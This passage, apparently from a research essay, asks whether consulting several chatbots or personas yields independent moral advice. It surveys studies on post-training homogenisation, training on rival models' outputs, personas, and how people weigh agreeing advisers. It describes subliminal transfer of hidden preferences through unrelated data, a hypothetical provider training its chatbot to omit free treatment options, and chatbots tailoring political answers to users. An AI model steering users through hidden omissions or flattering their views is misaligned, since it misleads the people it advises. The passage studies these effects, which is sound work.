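Think's 78% loss on a set of prompts about contested topics was among the steepest. This result is the closest to moral advice, but it needs careful reading because the answers, which had become similar in wording and subject, still often contradicted each other in a separate test. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several outlooks or just inconsistency.

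Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied concepts instead of whole answers. They used pairs of open models in which only one had gone through alignment (here, preference training). They simulated a population of people by giving each model invented identities or making its answers more random. In one task, each simulated person chose a colour twice for words such as "chalk" and "obligation". If people have different concepts, their answers should differ more from other people's than from their own second attempt. In the other task, the simulated people judged similarity between animals, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and between American politicians.

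Aligned models were generally less varied on both tasks, except in the Gemma family. On the second task, alignment lowered the estimated chance that a population held more than one version of a concept by about 8 percentage points. For real people, that chance was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models were much less varied than people even without alignment, so alignment can't be the main reason for the gap. Unlike people, the models were no more varied about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers take more care with political subjects.

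This is weaker evidence about human preferences than it seems, because AI models supplied the preferences in four of the five pairs. The fifth pair used human preferences, but its unaligned model gave too many unusable answers to be included. None of these experiments varied the written guidelines that some companies use.

Theory still gives good reason to expect similar preferences to produce similar models. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training towards a single score can turn a majority preference into near-total dominance. Suppose 60% of one company's raters, and 75% of another's, prefer a reply that reassures the woman. If each company trains its model to give whichever reply wins more often, both models will reassure her almost every time. The two groups of raters can differ as long as their majorities agree.

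The same process would make models differ more where majorities differ. Nearly all these figures measure variety within one model, as do Wright and colleagues' counts of claims, so they don't show that post-training makes five advisers predictable in the same way.

### Learning from other models' answers

Some companies train their models directly on the output of other companies' models, and Olmo 3 is a well-documented case. According to Karouzos and colleagues, its Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version then learned from answers by several of OpenAI's GPT models. Someone who chose Olmo as an alternative to DeepSeek and ChatGPT would be consulting a model trained partly on answers from both companies' models.

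Models can also come to agree by accident, because they learn from online text and chatbots now write so much of it. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots produce up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. To test the possible effect, they trained three copies of a small model, OPT-350m, one on maths and two on different sets of science questions. They then retrained the models over 15 rounds. Without text from the others, each model stayed poor at the others' subjects. When half the training data came from the three models' own output, each improved at the others' subjects until they all performed about equally.

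So the models gained skills and lost their differences through the same process. The experiment offers only suggestive evidence about opinions, because it measured performance on questions with known answers and its models started as copies of one another. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) suggests that learning from an unrelated model is harder. A small Qwen model improved most from text it had written itself, less from a close relative's text, and least from text by a model from another family. A newer, larger and more capable Qwen model was a worse source than an older one more closely related to the small model. This experiment also measured skill, not opinions.

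### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student often named owls as its favourite animal.

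Cloud and colleagues found that this required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student built the same way can best reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, and so it also picks up the love of owls. In a differently built model, the numbers don't correspond to that shift. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from a cat-loving Olmo model, it named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Transfer from Qwen to Olmo also failed.

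Researchers have disagreed about how worrying the effect is, even between related models. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they retrained the whole student. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing by training a small add-on, and often faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that this depended partly on the amount of training data. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time and a fully retrained one only 3%. But with vastly more data, which companies have, full retraining also passed on the preference.

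This hidden channel is probably a minor cause of agreement between rivals that train their own base models. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different bases. The channel matters more for advisers that share a base, as Tülu 3 does with Meta's Llama 3.1. A charity and a political party could each build an adviser on Llama, and if one adviser were trained on the other's answers, it might absorb a lean that nobody could find by reading those answers.

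A rival's text can still do harm. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers, and software removes any answer that refers to the thing it favours. The preference can still pass between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues agree with other researchers that this happens because subtle hints remain in the text, which people can often spot. If a company trains on a rival's advice, the main risk is that its model will learn what the advice says or implies.

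### Agreeing because the answer is right

The harmless explanation is that models agree more as they improve because there are fewer right answers than wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety both among all answers and among only the correct ones. On a set of programming problems, eliminating wrong answers accounted for 62% of the lost variety. On a test of following instructions, it accounted for only about 17%, and the rest was variety lost among good answers.

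So how innocent the agreement is depends on the task. An innocent explanation also can't fully account for agreement between models, because better models' mistakes were more alike too, at least on the measure Goel and colleagues used. Contested moral questions have no answer key, so the 78% loss on them could include some bad arguments that the model was right to drop, as well as outlooks that a user would have wanted to hear.

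### What it costs to build in difference

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with one set of data can produce several accurate predictors that rarely all fail the same person. The paper is purely theoretical and covers yes-or-no predictions, not language models. The obvious method, giving each predictor its own data, requires three times as much data for three predictors.

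The more efficient method uses a "replicable" learning procedure, which usually produces the same predictor from different samples if its internal random choices stay the same. Models built with the same random choices will therefore usually make the same mistakes. But since the result hardly depends on the sample, it must depend mostly on the random choices, so running the procedure again with new ones gives another chance to predict the person correctly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

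Each predictor keeps its accuracy, so the method's main drawback is that it needs more data. Suppose one person in a thousand is of some rare kind, and a developer has data on a thousand people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody of that kind, in which case every predictor may fail such people. Getting that chance below one in a thousand takes about seven times as much data. The method also relies on knowing the right answers and, like an ensemble, leaves one developer in control.

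Keeping variety in post-training has a more visible drawback. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety by skipping training on example answers and preferences. On school maths problems, they were right on 49% to 61% of first attempts, while Think was right on 93%. In story writing, Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, while RL-Zero won only about half. Broader training examples seem a better compromise, but Instruct still kept only about a third of the original variety. Researchers have proposed preference training that rewards variety directly, though Karouzos and colleagues cite work finding that current methods can't limit variety to where it is useful.

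They also conclude that using a finished model differently can't fix the problem. When they stopped Think from reasoning before it answered, its answers became no more varied, and its accuracy on tasks with checkable answers fell by 8 to 32 percentage points. But that test rules out only one approach. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made replies more varied, and they argue that the alternatives are still in the models, since unusual answers already turn up occasionally. Jiang and colleagues want changes in training because most users won't know how to ask for variety.

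Offering several answers by default might help those users. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, most replies gave only one, usually a river. But 132 of the 750 replies gave several, and most of those came from five models. Of the 37 images that appeared in the replies, 26 appeared only in replies that gave several.

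## Personas and repeated samples from a single model

If a model can still produce other answers, the woman might not need chatbots from five companies. She could ask one chatbot her question several times, or have it answer as a priest and then as an economist. Both methods take little effort, and researchers have tested them, though rarely on moral questions.

### Asking the same question again

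A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It gives every candidate a probability and draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a reply begins "It would", and the next word is "not" with a probability of 80% (leading to "not be wrong") or "be" with a probability of 20% (leading to "be wrong"). These odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature makes the less likely answer appear more often, but never makes it more likely than the other. Taking a majority vote favours the more likely answer even further. At odds of 4 to 1, the majority of nine replies is "not be wrong" 98% of the time.

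Taking the majority answer from repeated samples is useful when the model's most common answer is usually right. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models on questions with known answers. Taking the majority of nine replies instead of a single reply raised accuracy from 69.9% to 76.8% on academic questions and from 72.6% to 80.6% on common-sense ones. Varying the temperature across the nine replies made no measurable difference.

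Raising a model's temperature also adds little variety of opinion. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 questions from real chatbot users to seven models, on subjects such as religion, gender and social norms. Software extracted the opinions from 20 replies to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect. Higher settings might add more variety, but they eventually make the text incoherent.

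A better method is to ask for several answers in one prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this produced a more varied set than sampling single answers repeatedly. The woman can still repeat a question to check whether the verdict is stable, which ChatGPT's was not in the trolley experiment.

### Giving the model a role

Persona prompting means telling one model to answer as a particular kind of person or from a particular outlook. The woman could write "You are a hospital chaplain" above her question, then ask it again in a new conversation with "You are a family lawyer" above it. She could read the replies side by side, count how many reach each verdict, or have the model merge them into one answer.

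In Yao's experiment, a one-sentence persona stating an occupation increased the spread of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods, which included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably increase the spread further, and in three of the seven models it reduced the spread.

How the personas were used also mattered. Personas with full biographies produced 46% more distinct kinds of opinion than using no personas when each answered once. The gain was 82% when each also answered neutral follow-up questions, but only 15% when five personas discussed the question together, because they tended to converge. The woman should therefore get a wider range of opinions if she keeps her chaplain and lawyer personas in separate conversations and asks each what else they think.

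Choosing personas for their differences can increase variety further. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, 2026) used a search method that evolves personas to be as unlike one another as possible. On a creativity test about unusual uses for everyday objects, replies from these personas were 78.8% more diverse than replies to the plain request.

More variety doesn't mean better advice. Yao points out that implausible or irrelevant opinions could score well on the measures. Playing a role may also make a model less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues gave their small models eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and had them debate one another. Accuracy on school maths and common-sense questions was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than in debates without personas, and up to 7 points lower when the three personas were nearly identical. The woman would do better to ask about the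 treatment's success rate without assigning the model a role.

### Whether personas answer like the people they describe

A chaplain persona would be more valuable if it gave the advice that chaplains give. Researchers have mostly used surveys to test whether personas match the people they represent. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method of giving a language model demographic profiles to reproduce a population's range of opinions. That same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset and found that telling models to answer as members of a group still left large gaps between the models' opinions and the group's. In a later test on the same data, reported in *Modular Pluralism* (2024), ChatGPT was told which group to represent and picked that group's most common answer on 53% of questions.

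Newer tests suggest that personas are better at reproducing averages than individual differences. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, given detailed profiles of real people, produced average answers that correlated at 0.77 with the human averages across 133 survey items. The researchers then subtracted each item's average to see how well the model predicted how individuals differed from it. Part of this variation comes from how a particular person reacts to a particular question. On ten policy-support items, such reactions made up 56% of the variation, of which the model recovered 13 percentage points. On 29 other items, they made up 50%, of which it recovered 0.4 points.

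Personas also predict survey answers better for some sets of questions than for others. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that this may depend on how much people's answers vary.

Personas seem to make the most difference on political questions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), an assigned political persona accounted for 21% to 25% of the variation in stance for three of five models. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models play 1,144 invented people, with 26 attributes apiece, and rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale, but political outlook explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. Part of the difference between the two results may come from the profiles, since one attribute among 26 is easily overlooked.

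How much the ratings varied depended heavily on the model. When Qwen3-4B played the 1,144 people, it gave all of them the same rating on 17 of the scenarios. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play, used the whole scale, but nearly all the variation in its ratings was unrelated to the personas' politics. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so nobody knows how much variation there should have been. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) used human data, including answers to trolley-style dilemmas. For most models, the groups that disagreed most in real life were not the ones whose personas disagreed most.

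When a model does follow its persona, it may exaggerate. Xiao and colleagues also gave their personas a personality test. In the models that followed instructions most faithfully, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that personas misrepresent social groups and understate the variety within them. A user who asks for "a Catholic view" of her duty to her brother may therefore get a stereotype, with no sign that Catholics disagree about that duty.

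### Where the centre of the spread lies

A panel of personas can look balanced while the whole panel leans one way. Suppose people rate how wrong it would be to stop paying for the brother's treatment, from 0 to 10. Those who put independence first average 2, those in the middle 5, and those who put family duty first 8. A model with no persona answers 3, so it is two points more lenient than the human average. Suppose also that a persona moves the model's answer in the right direction, but only half as far as the real outlook departs from that average:

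persona's answer = 3 + 0.5 × (outlook's rating − 5)

| Outlook | People | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Independence first | 2 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 |
| Family duty first | 8 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Each persona shifts the answer, but the average is the model's own 3. Even the family-duty persona is more lenient than the average person. Adding a hundred more personas, balanced between the outlooks, would not change the average. A user who sees answers from 1.5 to 4.5 might reasonably take 3 for the moderate position, and trust it more than if the model had given only that answer.

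Real personas could behave better than this. If each one moved the answer halfway from 3 to the outlook's true rating, the three answers would be 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and half the lean would disappear. The average would then depend on which outlooks were on the panel, so whoever chose the personas could shift it.

No study has measured the centre in this way for moral advice, but personas often shift a model's answers only slightly. For example, telling models to answer as Chinese people barely changed their values. The high correlation in *Item-Mean Surrogates* doesn't rule out a lean, because subtracting two points from every answer would leave the correlation unchanged.

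### Models tuned to different communities

Training can change a model more thoroughly than an instruction can. *Modular Pluralism* describes a system in which a main model draws on smaller "community" models. The researchers made six of these by further training copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, each on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. When a user asks about a situation, all six write comments and the main model combines them into one reply. The system can also answer from one requested outlook or estimate how opinion is distributed across a population.

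In tests on situations with lists of relevant values, the combined replies covered 28% more of those values than the next best method when Llama 2 was the main model, and 50% more when ChatGPT was. The design also allows gaps to be filled later by adding models. Adding one trained on Asian or African cultural material brought answers 5% to 7% closer to survey results from countries in that region.

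However, the main model filters what the user reads. On average, the final reply reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences came from the main model itself. If a community model brought up the promise the woman made to her mother, the main model might leave it out of the reply.

The advantage also disappeared on a different subject. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on health situations, such as refusing a vaccine or donating a kidney. For all eight main models, in their ordinary chatbot versions, instructing the model to reflect diverse values covered more of the relevant values than using the community models did. ChatGPT's coverage was 32% with the instruction and 18% with the community models. The community models were trained on political news and social media, so they may have added little on health questions.

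Shetty and colleagues measured how much one reply covers, while Yao measured how much 20 replies differ. An instruction can broaden every reply in the same way, so their result need not conflict with Yao's finding that an instruction to consider diverse perspectives hardly helps.

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the community models with six personas written for each case, each with its own core value, ethical framework and stake in the outcome. On the original, more general test, the personas covered 30% of the relevant values and the community models 22%. Newer models wrote and voiced the personas, so the improvement can't be credited to personas alone. Zhong and colleagues also left the simple instruction out of their comparison. Judging by Shetty and colleagues' figures for the same health test, that instruction covered more values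 than the six personas did with four of the seven main models that both teams used. A person who wants a wider list of considerations could therefore reasonably start by asking for one.

### Persona panels and separately trained models

No study seems to put the same moral questions to both a panel of personas and a panel of separately trained models. The closest comparison uses creative tasks. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compares short stories and imaginative hypotheses, such as reasons why the stars might be vanishing one by one, produced with one Qwen model, with the same model playing various personas, and with models from five companies playing personas. The table gives the gains in variety as a percentage of the variety among people working alone.

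| Task | Who wrote the final answer | Gain from personas | Further gain from mixing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | AI | 24% | 20% |
| Stories | AI | 31% | 15% |
| Hypotheses | Person, using the AI's ideas | 0.4% | −2% |
| Stories | Person, using the AI's ideas | 0.6% | 7% |

When the AI wrote the answer, personas provided more than half of the total gain in variety. However, Nguyen and colleagues added the other models only after the personas, which favours personas in the comparison, and they didn't test five models without personas. When people wrote their own answers from the AI's ideas, which is closer to taking advice, personas added almost nothing and extra models helped only with stories. Their answers were already about as varied as those of people working alone.

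Separate models have a clearer advantage when advisers respond to one another. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams running on one model. Some of this difference may come from mixed teams containing a stronger member. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026) also reports that agents sharing one model rebutted each other less and repeated themselves more than agents running on different models.

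Part of a model's character persists whatever persona it plays. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which different models took turns playing the same personas. They could identify the model from the wording of posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. When the network had four models, the choice of model explained 32% of the variation in how many comments a post received, and the choice of persona explained 6%.

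*Stable Personas* (2026) measured how strongly models expressed the persona they had been told to adopt. The persona explained 92% of the variation and the model 0.3%, which seems to show the opposite. But a model can play a chaplain convincingly and still keep its own tendencies in everything the instruction doesn't mention.

### Personas and the provider that controls them

Personas can reveal some accidental omissions. If the chaplain persona mentions the promise to the woman's mother and the ordinary reply didn't, she gains a consideration to weigh and learns that the chatbot can omit it by default. This works only if she thinks of a persona who would raise it. Personas are less likely to correct a tendency that affects every role. In the study of political sycophancy, the assigned persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could pull a model's answers towards their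 own views. All the personas on a panel might therefore flatter her about equally.

Deliberate steering is even harder to expose. If a provider earned money from private clinics and trained its chatbot not to mention free treatment places, the chaplain, lawyer and economist personas would all leave them out, and their different styles would make the omission harder to suspect. When the steering comes from the provider's training, five personas of one model would all steer her on the same question every time, which five independent advisers would almost never do.

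The provider can also weaken an outlook by having the model play its defenders badly. The woman would hear a poor argument for family duty and conclude that no better one existed. She could limit the provider's control by writing the personas herself, or by running an openly downloadable model so that no company can add hidden instructions. Neither step would restore a consideration that the provider had trained the model to leave out, but a rival's adviser might mention the free places in its first reply.

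## How people respond to several advisers

A rival's adviser might tell the woman about the free treatment places, but she still has to decide how to weigh two different answers. Psychologists have long studied how people combine several opinions, and researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI advisers. None of these experiments seems to have had people consult competing providers' chatbots on a moral question and then decide for themselves. Even studies that cover several companies' chatbots often assign each person to just one, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* did. So the evidence comes from judgments about other things, such as calorie counts, film reviews and used-car prices.

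### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating overlapping reports as if each were entirely new. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured it with a task that had an exact right answer. Four computers each produced a rough estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly. The other three estimates reached them through intermediaries, each of which had averaged one of those estimates with the first computer's. Participants knew about the averaging and could have undone it.

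Suppose the first computer's estimate is 12 and the other three are all 4, so the average is 6. Each intermediary reports 8, so the screen shows 12, 8, 8 and 8. Someone who averages those numbers gets 9, because they count the first computer's estimate several times. On Enke and Zimmermann's scale, an answer of 6 scores 0 and an answer of 9 scores 1. The median score among 47 participants was 0.68, which corresponds to answering about 8. Among 47 others who saw the four original estimates, it was 0.05. Higher stakes, which almost doubled average earnings, barely reduced the neglect (0.65), but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero. So people can correct for overlap if the correction is easy and they know what overlaps.

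*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports a similar mistake among people reading news articles. In the experiment, 240 people read invented articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. The researchers repeated the experiment with other materials and 240 new people each time. The table shows how many points higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's.

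| What people read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Economy news, after recalling the sources | 14 | 11 |
| News about a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

People could pick the cited sources out of a list, so failing to notice the repetition doesn't explain this. The student essays produced the same result, even though the students had no expertise. It might be reasonable to trust an expert whom four journalists had all chosen to cite, but that reasoning works less well for students. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles sharing one. Even those people were 14 points more confident after reading one source four times, and 20 points more confident after reading four sources.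 They may have discounted the repetition a little, since an experiment with only about 40 people per group could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

People did discount repetition when asked whether a bear had been on campus and only one student claimed to have seen it. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when the truth is hard to know directly, which would include most moral questions. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes later tests by the psychologist Saskia Connor Desai, in which people partly discounted a repeated source if the link between the reports was unambiguous. Chatbots' replies rarely show such a link.

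None of these experiments involved AI advisers, so we can only infer that people would double-count the opinions of chatbots trained on the same writing. The inference is plausible because that overlap is harder to see than the same expert's name in four articles.

### When agreement reassures people

Agreement can make people more confident but less accurate. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in various foods, look at three other people's estimates, and revise their own if they wished. According to the instructions quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants read on half the trials that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they came from those closest to their own first guess. Yaniv and colleagues found that participants were more accurate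 after seeing the random estimates but more confident after seeing the similar ones.

The similar estimates couldn't correct people's errors much. Someone who guessed far too low saw three more low guesses and felt surer of the answer, even though the screen had explained why the guesses agreed. A warning that chatbots share training data might therefore not make people much less reassured when all five agree.

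Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) directly tested the effect of agreement among AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. They asked 348 people to predict, from short profiles, whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Each person gave an answer, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models that were each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The table shows what happened with three advisers when most of them disagreed with a person's first answer.

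| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched after a two-to-one split | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a two-to-one majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Trusting a unanimous panel was often sensible here, because these advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. But when all three were wrong, people gave up a correct answer between 58% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. People reported little pressure from the panels, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not clearly change how much people relied on them.

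Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and showed them GPT-5.1's verdict on each car. Some people also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed, so people had no good reason to trust the overall verdict more when they did.

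Showing the separate verdicts made people accept correct advice more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. Nobody had told participants that agreement was uninformative, and in ordinary life it usually is informative, so their mistake was understandable, and the woman could easily make it too.

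The experiment closest to moral advice is reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Each of 93 people talked with one, three or five AI agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents all took the same side. Their arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents, and agents in a group took turns presenting them.

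When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinion towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. A single agent with the same arguments moved it 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. When the agents agreed with a participant, people who talked with five became more extreme by 0.58 points, more than the 0.13 points for people who talked with three, but neither group differed reliably from those who talked with one.

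This is modest evidence that people respond to the number of AI systems taking a side as well as to their reasons. Each group had only about 30 people, and only one of the two topics, video games, showed a clear difference. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and Song and colleagues found younger people easier to influence. The agents shared one conversation with the participant, and some participants said they wanted to fit in. People who consulted five chatbots separately would probably feel less of that pressure.

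### What disagreement does

Disagreement among advisers could make people examine the question more carefully, or it could just make them trust the advice less. Experiments with AI advisers show the second effect more clearly. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, a dissenting adviser made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, but only 46% of the time when two of the three did.

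Overall, three advisers were slightly more helpful than one. People with three answered 73.7% of the income questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for people with one, and their median score on the dating questions was 68% instead of 64%. Their accuracy on the reoffending questions wasn't reliably higher. Five advisers weren't reliably better than one on any task. When the five split four to one, people's second answers were more accurate than their first, but when they split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate. Some participants said that disagreement confused them.

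Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied second opinions in three experiments. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that judged 15 of them correctly. Some people also saw another person's judgment of each review. When this second opinion usually agreed with the AI, people accepted the AI's mistakes 12 percentage points less often but rejected its correct answers 6 points more often. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy fell overall by about 1.6 points, a loss too small to be statistically reliable. If both changes stayed the same size, the second opinion would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

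In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants saw the same second opinions under the label "another AI model". The label made no clear difference. In two of the four versions with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than those who saw none.

The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. The published agreement rates imply that the opinions that usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the time, while those that usually disagreed were right only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Yet the opinions that usually disagreed reduced people's reliance on the AI the most. The second opinions also came without reasons, so people could compare only the two verdicts.

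These participants also made very little effort. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, but the median person finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. That is too fast to read them in full, so most participants must have skimmed or guessed. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the AI's reliability, and people in a hurry would be more likely to do that. Someone worried about her brother would presumably read more carefully.

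In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, seeing disagreement didn't make people more cautious. When the verdict from the photographs conflicted with the one from the specifications, people who could see the conflict followed the overall verdict about as often as people who couldn't. The overall verdict may have seemed to settle the matter. If so, a service that consulted several chatbots and then recommended an answer might lose much of the benefit of showing where they disagreed.

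Since all these tasks had right answers, the researchers could count mistakes. They didn't measure whether disagreement leads people to consider more reasons or defend their conclusions better, which matters more for moral deliberation. Extra caution gives some protection from steering, because a person who hesitates has at least not accepted the steered conclusion. But it also makes people hesitate over good advice, and an adviser could be used to prevent a decision by disagreeing with all the others.

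### When opposing arguments cancel out

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing "frames", which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. A proposal to limit urban growth, for example, can be presented as a question of preserving open space or of housing costs. When both sides used frames that people found strong, the two tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near where it would have been without either. A strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. Sometimes a weak frame set against a strong one moved opinion away from the side it was meant to support.

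This supports consulting advisers that lean in opposite directions, but only if they are about equally persuasive. Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by how persuasive people found it, not by how good its argument was. A persuasive adviser that steers could therefore defeat an honest one that explains itself badly. Even if the advisers' effects cancel out, the woman may not have deliberated. She could end up with her original opinion because she weighed both sides, or because the advisers pushed her equally hard in opposite directions.

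In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people were influenced more by the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed a firm opinion when they first heard about the issue were less affected by later messages. If the same holds for chatbots, someone who consults one this week and a rival next week may mostly adopt the rival's view. She would do better to read the two replies together, or to reread the first after reading the second.

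Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with rival chatbots, which can reply to each objection and produce far more arguments than a short political message. People may also pay less attention to the arguments than this research suggests. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up to the trolley study, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people whether or not it included an argument. If people respond mainly to verdicts, two opposing verdicts may leave them undecided however good the arguments are.

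### Choosing the adviser who agrees

Disagreement between advisers also lets people pick the one they like. There is some direct evidence of this with AI systems, though on politics rather than private moral questions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives.

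Most liberals and most conservatives chose the chatbot that shared their politics, but more than a third of conservatives didn't. The moderates' choices suggest that the left-leaning chatbot had some general appeal, which would exaggerate liberals' partisanship and understate conservatives'. A choice between two chatbots with opposite politics also makes politics unusually prominent, since real chatbots differ less openly.

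People still sort themselves by party when the differences between AI systems are less obvious. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose which system to use, with a reward for accuracy. Republicans and Democrats made different choices, even though the systems probably differed only modestly in substance. People chose the same system again 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They may have simply been satisfied with their earlier choice, but the result shows that people who have seen four options can quickly settle on one.

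*Political Sorting* also examines what could happen if companies then train their models on feedback from these divided audiences. Models that started out identical could drift apart, each towards its own users' views. Advisers would then vary more, which would benefit a user who consulted several. But this variety would exist because most users didn't consult several, and each of those users would hear less disagreement than before.

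Some advisers adapt to the person asking, so a user can find one that agrees with her without switching. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how six developers' chatbots answered questions about abortion from users who revealed their politics. GPT gave strongly liberal users strongly pro-abortion answers, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle. DeepSeek answered few of the questions, but the answers it did give were liberal for everyone except strong conservatives, who got strongly anti-abortion ones.

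A strong liberal who consulted both would therefore probably find that they agreed with her and with each other. The calorie estimates in Yaniv and colleagues' study were also similar because of the participant's own first guess, but those participants knew how the estimates had been selected. If the woman tells all five chatbots that she is exhausted and thinks she has done enough, their agreement may partly reflect her own opinion. She could test this by asking again in new conversations, presenting herself as a sister who feels she ought to keep paying.

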